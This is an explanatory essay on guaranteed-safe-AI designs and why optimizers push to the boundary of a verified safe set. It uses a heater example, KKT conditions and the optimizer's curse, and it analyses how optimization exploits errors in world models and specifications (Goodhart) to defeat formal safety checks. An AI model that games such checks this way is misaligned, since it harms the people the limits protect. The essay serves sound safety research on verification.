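# Why Optimizers Push to the Edge of a Verified Safe Set

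## What a verified safe set is and how an optimizer uses it

Guaranteed safe AI is a family of proposed designs in which an AI system's output reaches the world only after a formal check has shown it to be safe. The check uses a mathematical description of the world, since nobody can try every output in reality first. Most such systems would also have a job to do well, such as running a power grid cheaply. Their task is therefore one of constrained optimization, which means finding the best option that a set of limits permits. That option often lies against one of the limits. For example, an engineer who wants the cheapest beam that carries ten tonnes will usually end up with one that carries no more. Such a design is safe if the limit is in the right place, but a small error in the description of the world or in the definition of safety may make it dangerous.

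Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) named the family in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, a position paper whose seventeen authors include the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. They start from the weakness of testing, which can reveal unsafe behaviour but proves little when it finds none. ChatGPT, for example, went through months of evaluation before its release, yet users got round its safety precautions within a day. A proof can cover every case, but it requires a precise enough description of the world.

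### The three parts

The design has three components. The *world model* describes mathematically what would happen if someone carried out a given output. The *safety specification* formally states which outcomes are acceptable. The *verifier* proves that an output meets the specification according to the world model, or bounds the probability that it does. One of the paper's examples is a machine that makes DNA to order. Its world model relates molecular structure to disease, its specification rules out sequences that could help produce pathogens or toxins, and the machine should make a sequence only if the risk of harmful use stays below a conservative bound.

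An appendix to the paper states this formally. A policy π is a rule for choosing the system's next action based on its past observations and actions. The world model *m* takes a state and an action and returns a set of probability distributions over what happens next. The specification ψ assigns a number between 0 and 1 to each pair of policy and world model, and the verifier *V* computes or estimates that number. The system counts as guaranteed safe when *V*(π, *m*) is in a permissible set. For example, if the number is a probability of harm, the permissible set could be all values below one in a million.

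The paper ranks verifiers by strength from level 0, which gives no quantitative guarantee, through various kinds of testing, up to level 10, which gives a guarantee with a proof short enough for a person to read and check. Only levels 8 to 10 count as strong guarantees. Even a proof that the probability of failure is zero holds only relative to the world model.

That qualification explains why the world model returns a set of distributions. Where the designers do not know how something behaves, such as a person, the model can list many possible behaviours, and the verifier has to check the specification against all of them. A model that allows for every behaviour the real system can show, and usually others, is an *overapproximation*. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a defence of the framework, gives the example of a model that predicts only that the temperature will stay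 below 50. The prediction is vague, but if it is true, a safety proof can rely on it.

### One output, from proposal to acceptance

Suppose an AI system has to set a factory heater's only control, its output *x*. The *objective*, the quantity to maximize, is profit, which equals 10*x*. The *constraint* is the specification's temperature limit of 80 degrees. According to the world model, the temperature will be 20 + 6*x*.

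*Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024), the founding thesis of a research programme at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), describes how such a choice would be checked. Teams of people first audit the world model. The AI system then proposes an output together with a proof certificate, a record that lets a much simpler program confirm the proof. Nobody then has to trust the system that searched for the proof. Finding a proof may take a powerful AI, but Dalrymple and colleagues estimate that a checker needs a few hundred lines of human-written code.

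Suppose the system starts with *x* = 12. The model gives 92 degrees, so no valid proof exists, and the checker returns a counterexample or an error message. The system then tries *x* = 8. The model gives 68 degrees, the checker accepts the proof, and the profit is 80. This solution has 12 degrees of *slack*, which is the distance between the solution and the limit, in the limit's units and as the model computes it.

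Leaving those 12 degrees unused reduces profit. At *x* = 10 the model predicts exactly 80 degrees, the proof still holds, and the profit is 100. At *x* = 10.1 the model predicts 80.6 degrees and the checker rejects the plan. The best permitted output is therefore 10, and the temperature limit is an *active constraint*, meaning one that the chosen solution meets exactly.

The checker's replies helped the system get there. Dalrymple intends AI systems to use the checker this way, revising their outputs until they can verify them. In *Safeguarded AI*, the May 2026 revision of the thesis, Ammann wants the cycle of proposing and checking to run fast enough for AI agents working in parallel. Such feedback makes verification practical on a large scale. It also lets a search procedure find where the limit lies, as precisely as its time allows.

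Suppose the real temperature is 20 + 6.3*x*. The model then understates the heating effect by about 5%, an error that would be acceptable in many branches of engineering. At *x* = 10 the room reaches 83 degrees. The proof's arithmetic is correct, but it relies on the number 6, which was chosen before any proving began and is wrong. Ammann makes the general point that, as AI takes over the search for proofs, trust concentrates in the specifications and the assumptions around them. The check before acceptance cannot catch this mistake. A thermometer would reveal it once the heater was running, and designs in this family add monitors and backup controllers for that reason.

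### Verified and truly safe

The *verified set* contains all outputs that the verifier accepts, which for the heater means every *x* from 0 to 10. The *truly safe set* contains all outputs that are actually safe, whether or not the verifier accepts them. Since the real temperature is 20 + 6.3*x*, that means every *x* from 0 to about 9.52. An AI system and its designers can compute the verified set, or at least test whether an output is in it, but nobody has a list of the truly safe outputs.

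If the two sets overlap but are not identical, they can relate in three ways. The table shows each for the heater. Its last row adds a second mistake, a world model that wrongly predicts frozen pipes at any output below 2.

| Relation | Real temperature | Verified set | Truly safe set | Real temperature at *x* = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verified set inside the safe set | 20 + 5.7*x* | 0 to 10 | 0 to 10.53 | 77, safe |
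| Safe set inside the verified set | 20 + 6.3*x* | 0 to 10 | 0 to 9.52 | 83, unsafe |
| Partial overlap | 20 + 6.3*x* | 2 to 10 | 0 to 9.52 | 83, unsafe |

In the first row, however hard the optimizer pushes, the worst outcome is lost profit, because the verifier rejects some safe outputs. An accepted output can do harm only in the second and third rows. A model or verifier that never accepts an unsafe output is *sound*, and an overapproximating world model should be sound. Dalrymple and colleagues mention the same strategy for specifications, which can use conditions that are sufficient for safety but not necessary.

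Control theory has a precise version of the first row. Prajapat, Köhler and colleagues (2025), in *Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning*, study a controller, for a drone or a racing car, that has to learn how its vehicle moves while already driving it. The controller keeps a whole set of candidate models that fit the data so far. Policies that are safe under every candidate form the pessimistic set, and policies that are safe under at least one candidate form the optimistic set. The truly safe policies lie between the two:

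pessimistic set ⊆ truly safe set ⊆ optimistic set

If the true dynamics are among the candidates, the controller stays safe because it only executes policies from the pessimistic set. Prajapat and colleagues can guarantee that condition with a probability as high as the user chooses, given a known bound on how irregular the true dynamics are. If that bound is wrong, the guarantee no longer holds.

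The condition is slightly stronger than safety requires. *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration* (2026) points out that the system is still safe when the true dynamics lie outside the candidates, as long as, for every permitted combination of state and action, the model's worst case is at least as bad as what would really happen. The heater meets this test with a true coefficient of 5.7 and fails it with 6.3, though the model's error is the same size in both cases, because only the first error makes the model too pessimistic.

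Making a safe set sound can shrink it considerably, as Li, Hu and colleagues (2025) show in *Verifiable Safety Q-Filters via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability and Multiplicative Q-Networks*. For four standard control tasks, they trained neural networks to mark which actions are safe in which states. Because such a network only approximates the true answer, the set it marks as safe may include unsafe states. So they had a solver look for two kinds of counterexample: a state marked as safe that breaks the constraint, and a state from which every action leaves the marked set. They retrained the network on these counterexamples until the solver found no more. On their measure of size, the marked set shrank from 0.78 to 0.53 on the simplest task and from 0.66 to 0.50 on a robot arm. With a conventional network, the verified set was empty on all four tasks, which made it sound but useless. Even a verified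 set may contain errors if the equations of motion are wrong, since the proofs assume they are correct.

A mistaken specification can produce the second row of the table just as a mistaken world model can. Lahiri (2026), in *Intent Formalization*, gives an example from programming, where "safe" means correct. GPT-4, a language model, wrote a specification for a function that finds the common elements of two lists. It required every element of the result to occur in both lists and no element to occur twice. Expert reviewers labelled the specification "strong", yet an empty list satisfies it for any inputs, because it doesn't require the result to contain *all* the common elements. The verified set therefore includes every correct program and many wrong ones. An optimizer looking for the fastest program that meets this specification would presumably choose one that returns an empty list.

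Automated tests exposed the gap by altering correct results and observing whether the specification still accepted them. In the same evaluation they turned up three mislabelled specifications and two inconsistent ones, all of which the human reviewers had missed. The tests themselves need examples of correct results, however, and these have to come from somewhere. Lahiri argues that nothing except the user can settle whether a specification is the right one. (He calls a specification "sound" when it rejects no correct program, which is close to the reverse of the meaning here.)

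### Three claims about optimizers

An unsafe region inside the verified set causes harm only if the system picks an output from it. The heater's verifier accepts outputs from 0 to 10, and only those above 9.52, a little under 5% of the range, overheat the room. An operator who chose among the accepted outputs at random would overheat the room about one time in twenty-one, but a system that maximizes profit overheats it every time.

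Whether real AI systems resemble the heater depends on three claims, and any of them could fail without the others.

1. *The optimum lies at the boundary.* It does for the heater because profit keeps rising with output. If demand ran out and profit peaked at *x* = 7, the system would stop there, the real temperature would be 64 degrees, and the error in the model would hurt nobody.
2. *The model is least reliable at the boundary.* The heater's model is off by 0.3*x* degrees, so the error is largest at the highest output. In practice it could be the other way round, if engineers take their most careful measurements close to a known danger.
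3. *The AI searches hard enough to reach the boundary.* With one dial to turn this is trivial. A real plan may have thousands of variables, and a system that settled for the first accepted plan with a profit of 80 would run the heater at 8, where the room reaches about 70 degrees.

If the first claim holds, the second matters less than it may seem, because a solution without slack breaks the limit if the model understates the temperature at that point by any amount, even if the model is no less accurate there than elsewhere. The second claim adds that such errors are likely and large. Later sections test the three claims separately because the evidence for them differs greatly in kind and quality.

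Dalrymple and colleagues allow for a faulty world model. They write that if the model is wrong with a probability of at most ε at each of *n* steps, a policy that provably meets the specification in the model should meet it in reality with a probability of at least (1 − ε)^*n*. For an ε of 0.001 and 100 steps, this is about 90%. The calculation is right, but ε has to hold for the steps this particular policy takes. An error rate from ordinary operation could be much too low for a plan that a search has picked out of millions. The second and third claims are about whether it is.

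The paper warns that a stand-in for a concept like harm may agree well with human judgement in normal situations but diverge from it once a system optimizes against the stand-in, a pattern known as Goodhart's law. A safety specification therefore "may need to be highly accurate in order to remain robustly reliable", especially when the AI system is strong at optimization or planning.

The paper requires the score that a specification assigns to have a ceiling, so that a system can satisfy the specification completely and gain nothing by pushing it further. This helps when the specification is itself the target, but much less when the system also has a separate performance goal, as it would under Dalrymple's thesis, which asks for policies that combine certified safety with high performance. Every heater output from 0 to 10 satisfies the temperature limit completely, but the optimizer still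 selects 10 because of the profit term.

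## When the best permitted solution lies on the boundary

The heater's best output is 10 because profit rises with output and the temperature limit allows no more than 10. Other problems have thousands of variables and dozens of limits, and in some of them the best solution touches no limit. Whether the best solution lies on a limit depends on the shape of the objective and of the permitted set, and the mathematics of optimization gives fairly exact conditions for this.

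In its general form, the problem is to

maximize *f*(*x*) subject to *g*ᵢ(*x*) ≤ 0 for *i* = 1, …, *m*.

Here *x* stands for all the numbers the optimizer can choose, *f* is the objective, and each *g*ᵢ expresses one limit. A limit has slack when its *g*ᵢ is negative and is active when its *g*ᵢ is zero. For the heater, *f*(*x*) = 10*x* and *g*(*x*) = 6*x* − 60, which is the predicted temperature minus 80. A solution is *interior* if every limit has slack and lies on the boundary if at least one limit is active.

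### Why an interior maximum has to be flat

Suppose a solution has slack in every limit, and *f* and all the *g*ᵢ vary smoothly. A small enough step in any direction uses up only part of the slack, so it leads to another permitted solution. The gradient ∇*f* lists the slope of *f* in each variable and points in the direction in which *f* rises fastest. A short step *t*∇*f* raises the objective by roughly *t*‖∇*f*‖², unless every slope is zero. An interior solution can therefore be the best one only where the objective is flat in every direction.

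If the gradient is never zero inside the set, no interior solution can be the best. A continuous objective has a maximum on any closed and bounded set, so the maximum must lie on the boundary. According to *Design Optimized*, the website of the engineering textbook *Principles of Optimal Design*, arguments of this kind assume that an optimal solution exists, which is not always easy to prove. If the set were unbounded because the heater had no temperature limit, for example, its profit of 10*x* would have no maximum.

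A single variable can force the optimum to the boundary. The gradient is zero only where the slope in every variable is zero, so an objective that always rises with one variable has no flat point, whatever it does in the others. In a factory plan with 1,000 settings, for example, 999 might work best at some moderate value while profit always rises with the last. The optimum then lies on the boundary, and at least one active limit must involve that last setting, or the optimizer could raise it further. Principles of Optimal Design explains that design models often have boundary optima because their objectives are frequently monotonic, meaning they only rise or only fall.

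### The Karush-Kuhn-Tucker conditions

A more general test covers both kinds of optimum. Kuhn and Tucker, in *Nonlinear Programming*, published it in 1951. William Karush had obtained the same result in a 1939 master's thesis at the University of Chicago, as Cottle (2012) recounts, and textbooks now use all three names. Boyd and Vandenberghe, in *Convex Optimization*, state the conditions for minimization. For a maximum at the point *a*, they become:

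1. *g*ᵢ(*a*) ≤ 0 for every *i*. The solution respects every limit.
2. λᵢ ≥ 0 for every *i*. Each limit has a *multiplier* λᵢ, which is never negative.
3. λᵢ*g*ᵢ(*a*) = 0 for every *i*. A limit with slack has a multiplier of zero, and a limit with a positive multiplier is active. This condition is called *complementary slackness*.
4. ∇*f*(*a*) = λ₁∇*g*₁(*a*) + … + λₘ∇*g*ₘ(*a*). The gradient of the objective is a weighted sum of the gradients of the limits.

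In the fourth condition, the gradient of each active limit points straight out of the permitted set. If the direction of improvement is a sum of these outward directions, any small step that improves the objective also breaks at least one active limit. At an interior solution all the multipliers are zero, so the condition reduces to ∇*f*(*a*) = 0, the flat point described earlier.

For the heater, the slope of profit is 10 and the slope of the limit is 6, so the fourth condition is 10 = 6λ. The multiplier λ is therefore about 1.67. Because it is positive, complementary slackness implies that the optimum is at 80 degrees.

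Complementary slackness has a short proof. Define *L*(*x*) = *f*(*x*) − λ₁*g*₁(*x*) − … − λₘ*g*ₘ(*x*), which is the objective minus a charge for every unit by which *x* exceeds a limit, plus a credit for every unit of slack. Boyd and Vandenberghe assume *strong duality*, which means that, for the right multipliers, the highest value of *L* over all *x*, permitted or not, equals the best permitted value of *f*. Then

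*f*(*a*) = max *L*(*x*) ≥ *L*(*a*) = *f*(*a*) − Σλᵢ*g*ᵢ(*a*) ≥ *f*(*a*).

The last step holds because no λᵢ is negative and no *g*ᵢ(*a*) is positive. Since the chain begins and ends with the same number, both inequalities must be equalities, so Σλᵢ*g*ᵢ(*a*) = 0. None of the terms is positive, so each must be zero. For the heater, *L*(*x*) = 10*x* − (10/6)(6*x* − 60) = 100 for every *x*. If each degree cost 1.67, the operator would neither gain by overheating the room nor lose by leaving it cooler.

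The theorem needs the boundary to be reasonably well behaved. Kuhn and Tucker give an example where the theorem fails: maximize *x*₁ subject to *x*₂ ≤ (1 − *x*₁)³, with neither variable negative. The permitted set narrows to a sharp point (a cusp) at (1, 0), and the optimum is at its tip. Both active limits have vertical gradients there, and the objective's gradient is horizontal. No weighted sum of the limits' gradients can equal it, so no multipliers exist even though the optimum is on the boundary. The gain from relaxing the first limit has no finite rate at that point; for example, relaxing it by one millionth raises the best *x*₁ by one hundredth.

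### What a multiplier measures

Where multipliers exist, each is the rate at which the best achievable objective would rise if someone relaxed the corresponding limit. If the heater's limit moved from 80 to 81 degrees, the best output would rise from 10 to 10.17 and the profit from 100 to 101.67, so the multiplier is 10/6 per degree. The multiplier also gives the profit lost by staying below the limit. The plan with an output of 8 left 12 degrees unused and gave up 12 × 10/6 = 20 in profit.

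The multiplier is constant here because everything in the example is linear. With diminishing returns, it changes as the limit moves. Suppose profit were 20*x* − 0.625*x*². The best permitted output is still 10, the profit is 137.5, and the multiplier is 7.5/6 = 1.25. Relaxing the limit by 12 degrees gains 12.5 and tightening it by 12 loses 17.5, whereas the multiplier alone would predict a change of 15 in each case. Boyd and Vandenberghe prove more generally that, under strong duality, the gain per unit from loosening a limit is at most the multiplier and the loss per unit from tightening it is at least the multiplier. Designers who use only the multiplier to estimate the loss from a large safety margin will therefore tend to underestimate it.

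Kuhn and Tucker interpret the multipliers as prices in an economy. The variables are activities, the limits are stocks of basic goods, and slack is unused stock. A good in surplus at the optimum has a price of zero. For a verified system, a positive multiplier on a safety limit means that the system could do its job better if the limit were looser, and that an error in the position of the limit would change the plan.

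A limit can be active and still have a multiplier of zero. If profit were 10*x* − 0.5*x*², it would peak at *x* = 10, where the predicted temperature is right at the 80-degree limit. Removing the limit would not change the solution. A positive multiplier is therefore stronger evidence than an active limit that the optimizer would exceed the limit if allowed.

### An optimum that never reaches the limit

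Suppose instead that customers have less use for each additional unit of heat, so that profit is 10*x* − 0.625*x*². Its slope is 10 − 1.25*x*, which is zero at *x* = 8. The profit there is 40, compared with 37.5 at the limit, and the predicted temperature is 68 degrees. The multiplier is zero, and raising the limit to 90 or 100 degrees would not change the plan.

At an output of 8, the room stays within the limit despite the model error that overheated it at full output. It would exceed the limit only if the true coefficient were above 7.5, a quarter more than the model assumes.

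This protection comes from the market for heat, though, not from the safety check. If the price of heat doubled, profit would become the 20*x* − 0.625*x*² of the earlier example, which peaks at an output of 16, past the limit. The best permitted output would jump from 8 to 10, although neither the world model nor the specification had changed. Whether the optimum is interior therefore depends on both the limit and the objective, so a safety case that relies on an interior optimum has to be reopened whenever the objective changes.

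### Linear, convex and concave objectives

A function is *convex* if a mixture of two solutions never scores more than the same mixture of their scores. In the definition that Kuhn and Tucker use, for any two solutions *p* and *q* and any θ between 0 and 1,

*f*((1 − θ)*p* + θ*q*) ≤ (1 − θ)*f*(*p*) + θ*f*(*q*).

The right-hand side is an average of two numbers, so it can't exceed the larger one. Therefore, no point on the line between *p* and *q* is better than both ends.

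Suppose the objective is convex and the permitted set is closed, bounded and convex. A set is convex if it contains the whole line segment between any two of its members. A line through any interior point can be extended both ways until it leaves the set. Because the objective is convex, one of the two end points is at least as good as the starting point. If that end point lies in the middle of a flat face or an edge, we can repeat the step with a line within that face or edge. The process stops at an *extreme point*, which lies between no two other points in the set. A convex objective therefore always has a maximum at an extreme point.

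A linear objective is convex, and if the limits are linear too, the permitted set has flat sides and its extreme points are its corners, or vertices. So a linear program with a bounded permitted set always has an optimum at a vertex. If the objective is constant along an edge that meets this vertex, every point on the edge is also optimal.

For a *concave* function the inequality is reversed, so a mixture of two points can score higher than either one. Diminishing returns produce this shape, as in 10*x* − 0.625*x*². A concave objective may peak inside the set, but it doesn't have to. A profit of 100 log(1 + *x*) has diminishing returns at every output but never stops rising, so its best permitted output is again 10. An interior optimum requires returns that turn negative before the limit, or competing uses for the same resources.

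When an optimizer maximizes a concave objective over a convex set, any safety limit that lowers the best achievable value has no slack at the optimum. Suppose that the best solution without the safety limit would be *q*, and that the limit rules out *q* and every equally good solution. Let *p* be the best solution that remains. Moving a little way from *p* towards *q* improves the objective and respects all the other limits. If the safety limit had slack at *p*, it would permit this small move too, and *p* would not be the best. The safety limit must therefore be active at *p*, meaning that it has no slack there.

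The rule can fail for objectives with several peaks. A factory's profit might have a high peak at an output of 14 and a lower one at 5. The limit rules out 14, where the model predicts 104 degrees. If profit at 10, the highest permitted output, is lower than at 5, the best permitted output is 5, where the predicted temperature is 30 degrees below the limit. Many real objectives have several peaks, and for them the rule is at best a strong tendency.

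### Safety limits and resource limits

The reasoning above applies equally to limits that protect people and limits that protect a budget. *Safe Learning and Optimization Techniques* (Kim, Allmendinger and López-Ibáñez, 2021) separates the two in its problem statement. A *feasibility constraint* covers things such as instrument settings or design requirements, and violating one has no serious consequence. Violating a *safety constraint* may wreck equipment or kill someone. A solution can satisfy all the constraints of one type and violate one of the other, so an optimum may be at the budget limit while staying well within the safety limits.

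Suppose we add a second heater in a neighbouring hall, where each unit of its output *y* warms the first room by only 2 degrees. The temperature limit becomes 20 + 6*x* + 2*y* ≤ 80. The two heaters also share 12 units of power, so *x* + *y* ≤ 12. The first heater still earns 10 per unit. The permitted set has four corners, and the table gives the total profit at each when the second heater earns 6 per unit and when it earns 12.

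| Corner (*x*, *y*) | Predicted temperature | Power used | Profit if *y* earns 6 | Profit if *y* earns 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 20 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (10, 0) | 80 | 10 | 100 | 100 |
| (9, 3) | 80 | 12 | **108** | 126 |
| (0, 12) | 44 | 12 | 72 | **144** |

If the second heater earns 6, the best plan is (9, 3) and both limits are active. The fourth Karush-Kuhn-Tucker condition gives one equation for each heater, and solving them gives a multiplier of 1 for temperature and 4 for power. Raising the temperature limit by one degree would therefore add 1 to earnings, and one more unit of power would add 4. If the second heater earns 12, the best plan is (0, 12). This plan is also a corner and uses all the power, but it stays 36 degrees below the safety limit, so the world model could be badly wrong about the temperature without anyone being harmed.

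This kind of slack lasts only while the resource is scarce. With more than 30 units of power, the second heater alone could bring the room to 80 degrees, and the safety limit would become active. An AI system whose plans look comfortably safe while computing power or money is short may stop producing them once it has more of either.

Kim and colleagues also mention a common special case in which the safety measure is the objective itself, and a solution is unsafe if its score falls below some threshold. Here the optimizer moves away from the safety limit as it finds better solutions. The boundary problem arises only when improving performance reduces safety, as when more heat raises both profit and danger.

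With many variables, resource limits and simple bounds usually make up most of the active constraints. A corner in *n* dimensions is a point where at least *n* limits meet. If a linear plan has 1,000 variables, each between zero and some maximum, and three safety limits, then at least 997 of the limits active at any corner are bounds on single variables, so nearly every variable is at zero or its maximum. Knowing that the plan is at a corner doesn't establish whether any of the safety limits are active.

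### Discrete choices

Some outputs, such as DNA sequences and computer programs, can't vary smoothly. Each differs from its neighbours by at least one symbol, so the permitted set consists of separate points and has no interior in the geometric sense. Slack is still meaningful because the verifier computes a temperature or a risk for each option.

Coarse choices leave slack by accident. If the heater's dial moves in steps of 3, the best permitted output is 9. The model predicts 74 degrees, and the real temperature of 76.7 is safe. With steps of 0.7, the best permitted output is 9.8, and the model predicts 78.8 degrees, but the room actually reaches 81.7. The slack is always less than the warming that one more step would cause. Combining many discrete choices makes the effective steps very small. Twenty machines that can each be on or off allow more than a million combinations, and an optimizer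 can often swap one machine for a slightly more powerful one until hardly any slack remains.

Multipliers lose their exact meaning in such problems. With steps of 3, loosening the limit from 80 to 91 degrees doesn't change the profit, but loosening it to 92 raises the profit by 30. Boyd and Vandenberghe give the example of sorting *n* items into two groups at the lowest cost, which has 2ⁿ possible solutions. The multipliers still give a lower bound on the cost, but strong duality can fail, so the lowest cost may be higher than the bound.

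### Akin's eighth law

Experienced engineers may find these boundary solutions suspicious. The eighth law in *Akin's Laws of Spacecraft Design*, from the University of Maryland Space Systems Laboratory, is "In nature, the optimum is almost always in the middle somewhere." It advises engineers to distrust claims that the optimum is at an extreme point. The central theorem of linear programming is the opposite result.

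Cook (2015), in *Natural optima occur in the middle*, argues that nature is often approximately linear over some useful range, but the approximation tends to break down at the extremes, and the neglected curvature pulls the optimum back towards the middle. When a model puts the optimum at an extreme point, an unrealistic feature of the model may be the reason. A commenter on the article quoted the physicist Richard Feynman's advice to choose gears from the middle of the catalogue. Gears at one end have so many teeth that they are hard to make, and those at the other end have so few that they break easily. An engineer who considered both problems would prefer the middle even without an imposed limit.

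Another reader of Cook noticed that Akin's thirteenth law seems to conflict with the eighth. Under the thirteenth, design follows from requirements, and nothing justifies making a design even slightly better than required. An engineer who followed it literally would leave no slack in any requirement. The two laws are compatible if the eighth applies to drawbacks that grow gradually and the thirteenth to written limits, such as a safety specification. In the heater's model, 79.9 degrees is just as acceptable as 50, and the objective omits the wear on equipment and the discomfort of workers as the room warms up. If the objective included those drawbacks, the optimum might move away from the boundary. Later sections cover logarithmic barriers, which add an artificial penalty of this kind.

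In *When Goodharting is optimal*, Armstrong (2019) reaches a similar diagnosis for AI. A robot stands between two squares and doesn't know which one to occupy. It assigns a 50.1% chance that each turn on the left square earns a reward of 1 and a 49.9% chance that each turn on the right square does, and it can't learn more. The expected reward per turn is 0.501 on the left and 0.499 on the right, so the best policy is to go left and stay there forever. Shifting the probabilities by a fraction of a percentage point would be enough to send the robot to the right forever.

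Armstrong then makes the rewards diminish slightly, so that after *n* turns on a square, the next turn there earns 1/(log *n* + 1). If the robot also discounts future rewards, its best policy is to keep returning to both squares, for any nonzero probabilities. The extreme policy was correct for the linear rewards, but Armstrong argues that it looks wrong because people know their real preferences have diminishing returns, which the model left out. The robot's case differs from the heater's in that its two goals compete for the same turns, so mildly diminishing returns are enough to produce a compromise.

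### What real design problems show

Theory doesn't determine how often practical problems have each shape. The most direct evidence comes from mechanical engineering. *Boundary Exploration for Bayesian Optimization With Unknown Physical Constraints* (Tian, Zuniga and colleagues, 2024) studies problems where experiments are expensive and nobody knows beforehand which designs will work. One example is an aircraft wing that should be as light as possible. The designer removes material until the wing starts to break, so the best design is the last one before failure. Another is a motor that moves a stage faster as the voltage rises, until it overheats and burns out.

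They checked nine standard design problems, including a truss, a welded beam, a pressure vessel and a roller bearing. Where the best solution was not already known, they approximated it by running an evolutionary search algorithm for millions of evaluations. All nine problems had at least one active constraint at the optimum, but only 14 of their 66 constraints were active in total. The speed reducer, a type of gearbox, had two active constraints out of 11, and a cantilever beam with 30 variables had one out of 21.

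Tian and colleagues used this regularity to build a search method. It trains neural networks to predict which designs will work, then concentrates on promising designs that are likely to work or fall just outside the predicted boundary. It did as well as or better than the established methods on most of the problems, though one rival slightly outperformed it on the 30-variable beam. A version that searched only inside the predicted boundary did worse on problems with many variables. A failed trial in a physical laboratory may break something, but a plan that a verifier rejects wastes only computing time.

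Nine problems from one field are a small sample, and their constraints may differ from those in safety specifications. Tian and colleagues study limits that physics imposes, which designers discover by pushing a design until it fails. They say that when users impose the constraints themselves, the optimum may lie in the interior. For example, a regulator could set a temperature limit so generous that no profitable plan comes near it. But the rule for concave objectives narrows this exception considerably, because under that rule a limit with slack isn't preventing anything the optimizer would otherwise do.

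### Volume near the surface

A plan that lies close to the edge of the permitted set wasn't necessarily pushed there by an optimizer, because in high dimensions nearly all of a set's volume is close to its edge. Scaling a *d*-dimensional shape by 1 − ε multiplies its volume by (1 − ε)ᵈ, as the lecture notes *Introduction to High Dimensional Data* explain. For a 100-dimensional ball and an ε of 0.05, the smaller ball has 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%, of the original volume. The other 99.4% lies within 5% of the radius from the surface, and half of all randomly chosen points lie within 0.7%.

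A cube makes it easier to see how an optimizer differs from random choice. Suppose a plan has 100 settings, each between 0 and 1, and call a setting extreme if it is below 0.025 or above 0.975. A random plan has a 99.4% chance of at least one extreme setting, the same as for the ball. But any particular setting has only a 2.5% chance of being above 0.975, and a typical random plan has about five extreme settings. An optimizer whose profit rises with every setting would set all 100 to exactly 1.

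Comparing the system's plans with plans drawn at random from the verified set can show whether optimization is pushing them toward a particular limit. If the system's plans consistently have much less slack in that limit, and loosening it would improve performance, optimization is the likely cause. The comparison must use one named limit because even a random plan can pass close to some limit as a result of the set's geometry.

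## Why errors concentrate at the chosen solution

The solution an optimizer chooses may be less safe than most others the verifier accepts, for two separate reasons. It often has little slack, so even a small error in the world model can put it over the limit. The model may also overestimate the solution's safety, because a search through many candidates tends to find the model's mistakes.

The heater example shows only the effect of little slack, because one wrong coefficient causes the error at every setting. Selection matters when there are many candidates, each with its own error.

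### Little slack

Suppose the error in the model's prediction for a plan is normally distributed, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one degree. A plan with no slack then exceeds the limit half the time. One degree of slack lowers the chance to 16%, two degrees to 2.3% and three degrees to 0.135%. These figures don't depend on how anyone arrived at the plan, so a plan with no slack has a 50% risk even if it's the only one an engineer considers.

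A more accurate model doesn't change the 50%, because without slack only the direction of the error determines whether the room exceeds the limit. If the standard deviation falls from 1 degree to 0.1, the room still exceeds the limit half the time, though by a tenth as much on average. The smaller error does reduce the slack needed for the same protection, from 3 degrees to 0.3.

### The optimizer's curse

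Searches favour overrated candidates, an effect known in decision analysis by the title of Smith and Winkler's (2006) paper, *The Optimizer's Curse*. They consider someone who estimates the value of several alternatives and picks the one with the highest estimate. Even if each estimate is unbiased, meaning right on average, the winning estimate is too high on average, because an alternative is more likely to be picked if its error happens to be favourable.

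Their simplest example has three alternatives that are all worth zero. The estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so the decision maker should expect to be disappointed by that amount. With ten alternatives the expected disappointment is 1.54, and the same calculation gives about 3.24 for 1,000. The expected disappointment keeps growing with the number of alternatives, but more and more slowly.

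Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, gives a short proof that the average disappointment is never negative. Write *v* for true values and *e* for estimates, let *c* be the chosen alternative and let *b* be the one that is truly best. Then

*e*(*c*) − *v*(*c*) ≥ *e*(*c*) − *v*(*b*) ≥ *e*(*b*) − *v*(*b*).

The first step holds because *b* is worth at least as much as *c*, and the second because *c* has the highest estimate. The last expression is the error for one fixed alternative. That error averages zero, so the disappointment on the left averages at least zero.

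The curse is weaker when the alternatives differ in true value. If three alternatives are worth −1, 0 and 1, the decision maker picks the best one 73% of the time and the expected disappointment is 0.54. The original paper gave 0.22 for this case. In a correction, Smith and Winkler (2007) traced the error to their simulation and noted that the disappointment fades more slowly than they had reported.

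The bias is also weaker when estimates share errors. Suppose two alternatives have the same true value, and each estimate is equally likely to be too high or too low by a fixed amount. If the errors are independent, at least one estimate is too high 75% of the time, and the decision maker picks it. If the errors are always the same, both estimates are too high half the time and too low half the time, so there is no bias on average. Smith and Winkler expect some positive correlation in practice, because estimates often share inputs. For example, every plan for developing an oil field may rely on the same guess about how much oil is there.

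More data makes the errors smaller but doesn't remove the tendency. *Smoothed f-Divergence Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2023) considers the common method of replacing an unknown probability distribution with a sample and optimizing against that. As the sample grows, the probability of overestimating how good the result is does not shrink to zero. This may be tolerable for a value estimate, because the overestimate becomes small, but for a safety limit without slack, the probability of an error matters more than its size.

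### From values to safety limits

A verifier accepts or rejects plans without ranking them by safety. The curse still applies in a modified form, because an unsafe plan gets into the verified set only if the model understates its danger.

Suppose a factory has 1,000 possible heating plans that would each really bring the room to 83 degrees. The model's errors are independent, with the same standard deviation of one degree. To accept one of these plans, the verifier needs a prediction that is at least three degrees too low, which happens with a probability of 0.135%. The chance that it accepts at least one is

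1 − (1 − 0.00135)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 74%.

With 100 plans the chance would be about 13%, and with 10,000 it would be nearly certain.

Whether a wrongly accepted plan does harm depends on the objective. Suppose there are also 1,000 safe plans, all accepted, and the best of them earns 100. If each unsafe plan earns 110, the optimizer chooses an unsafe plan whenever one is accepted, which happens 74% of the time. Picking an accepted plan at random would give an unsafe one only about once in 740 tries. If the unsafe plans earned only 90, the optimizer would never choose them. The calculation therefore applies only when unsafe plans earn more than the best safe plan, as they do whenever more heat means more profit.

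The 74% also assumes that the errors are independent. If all 1,000 predictions shared a single error, perhaps from a wrong outdoor temperature, they would all pass or fail together, and the chance would be 0.135% again. Real models are somewhere in between. Plans that differ only slightly have nearly the same error, so a million variations on one design may count as only a few independent candidates.

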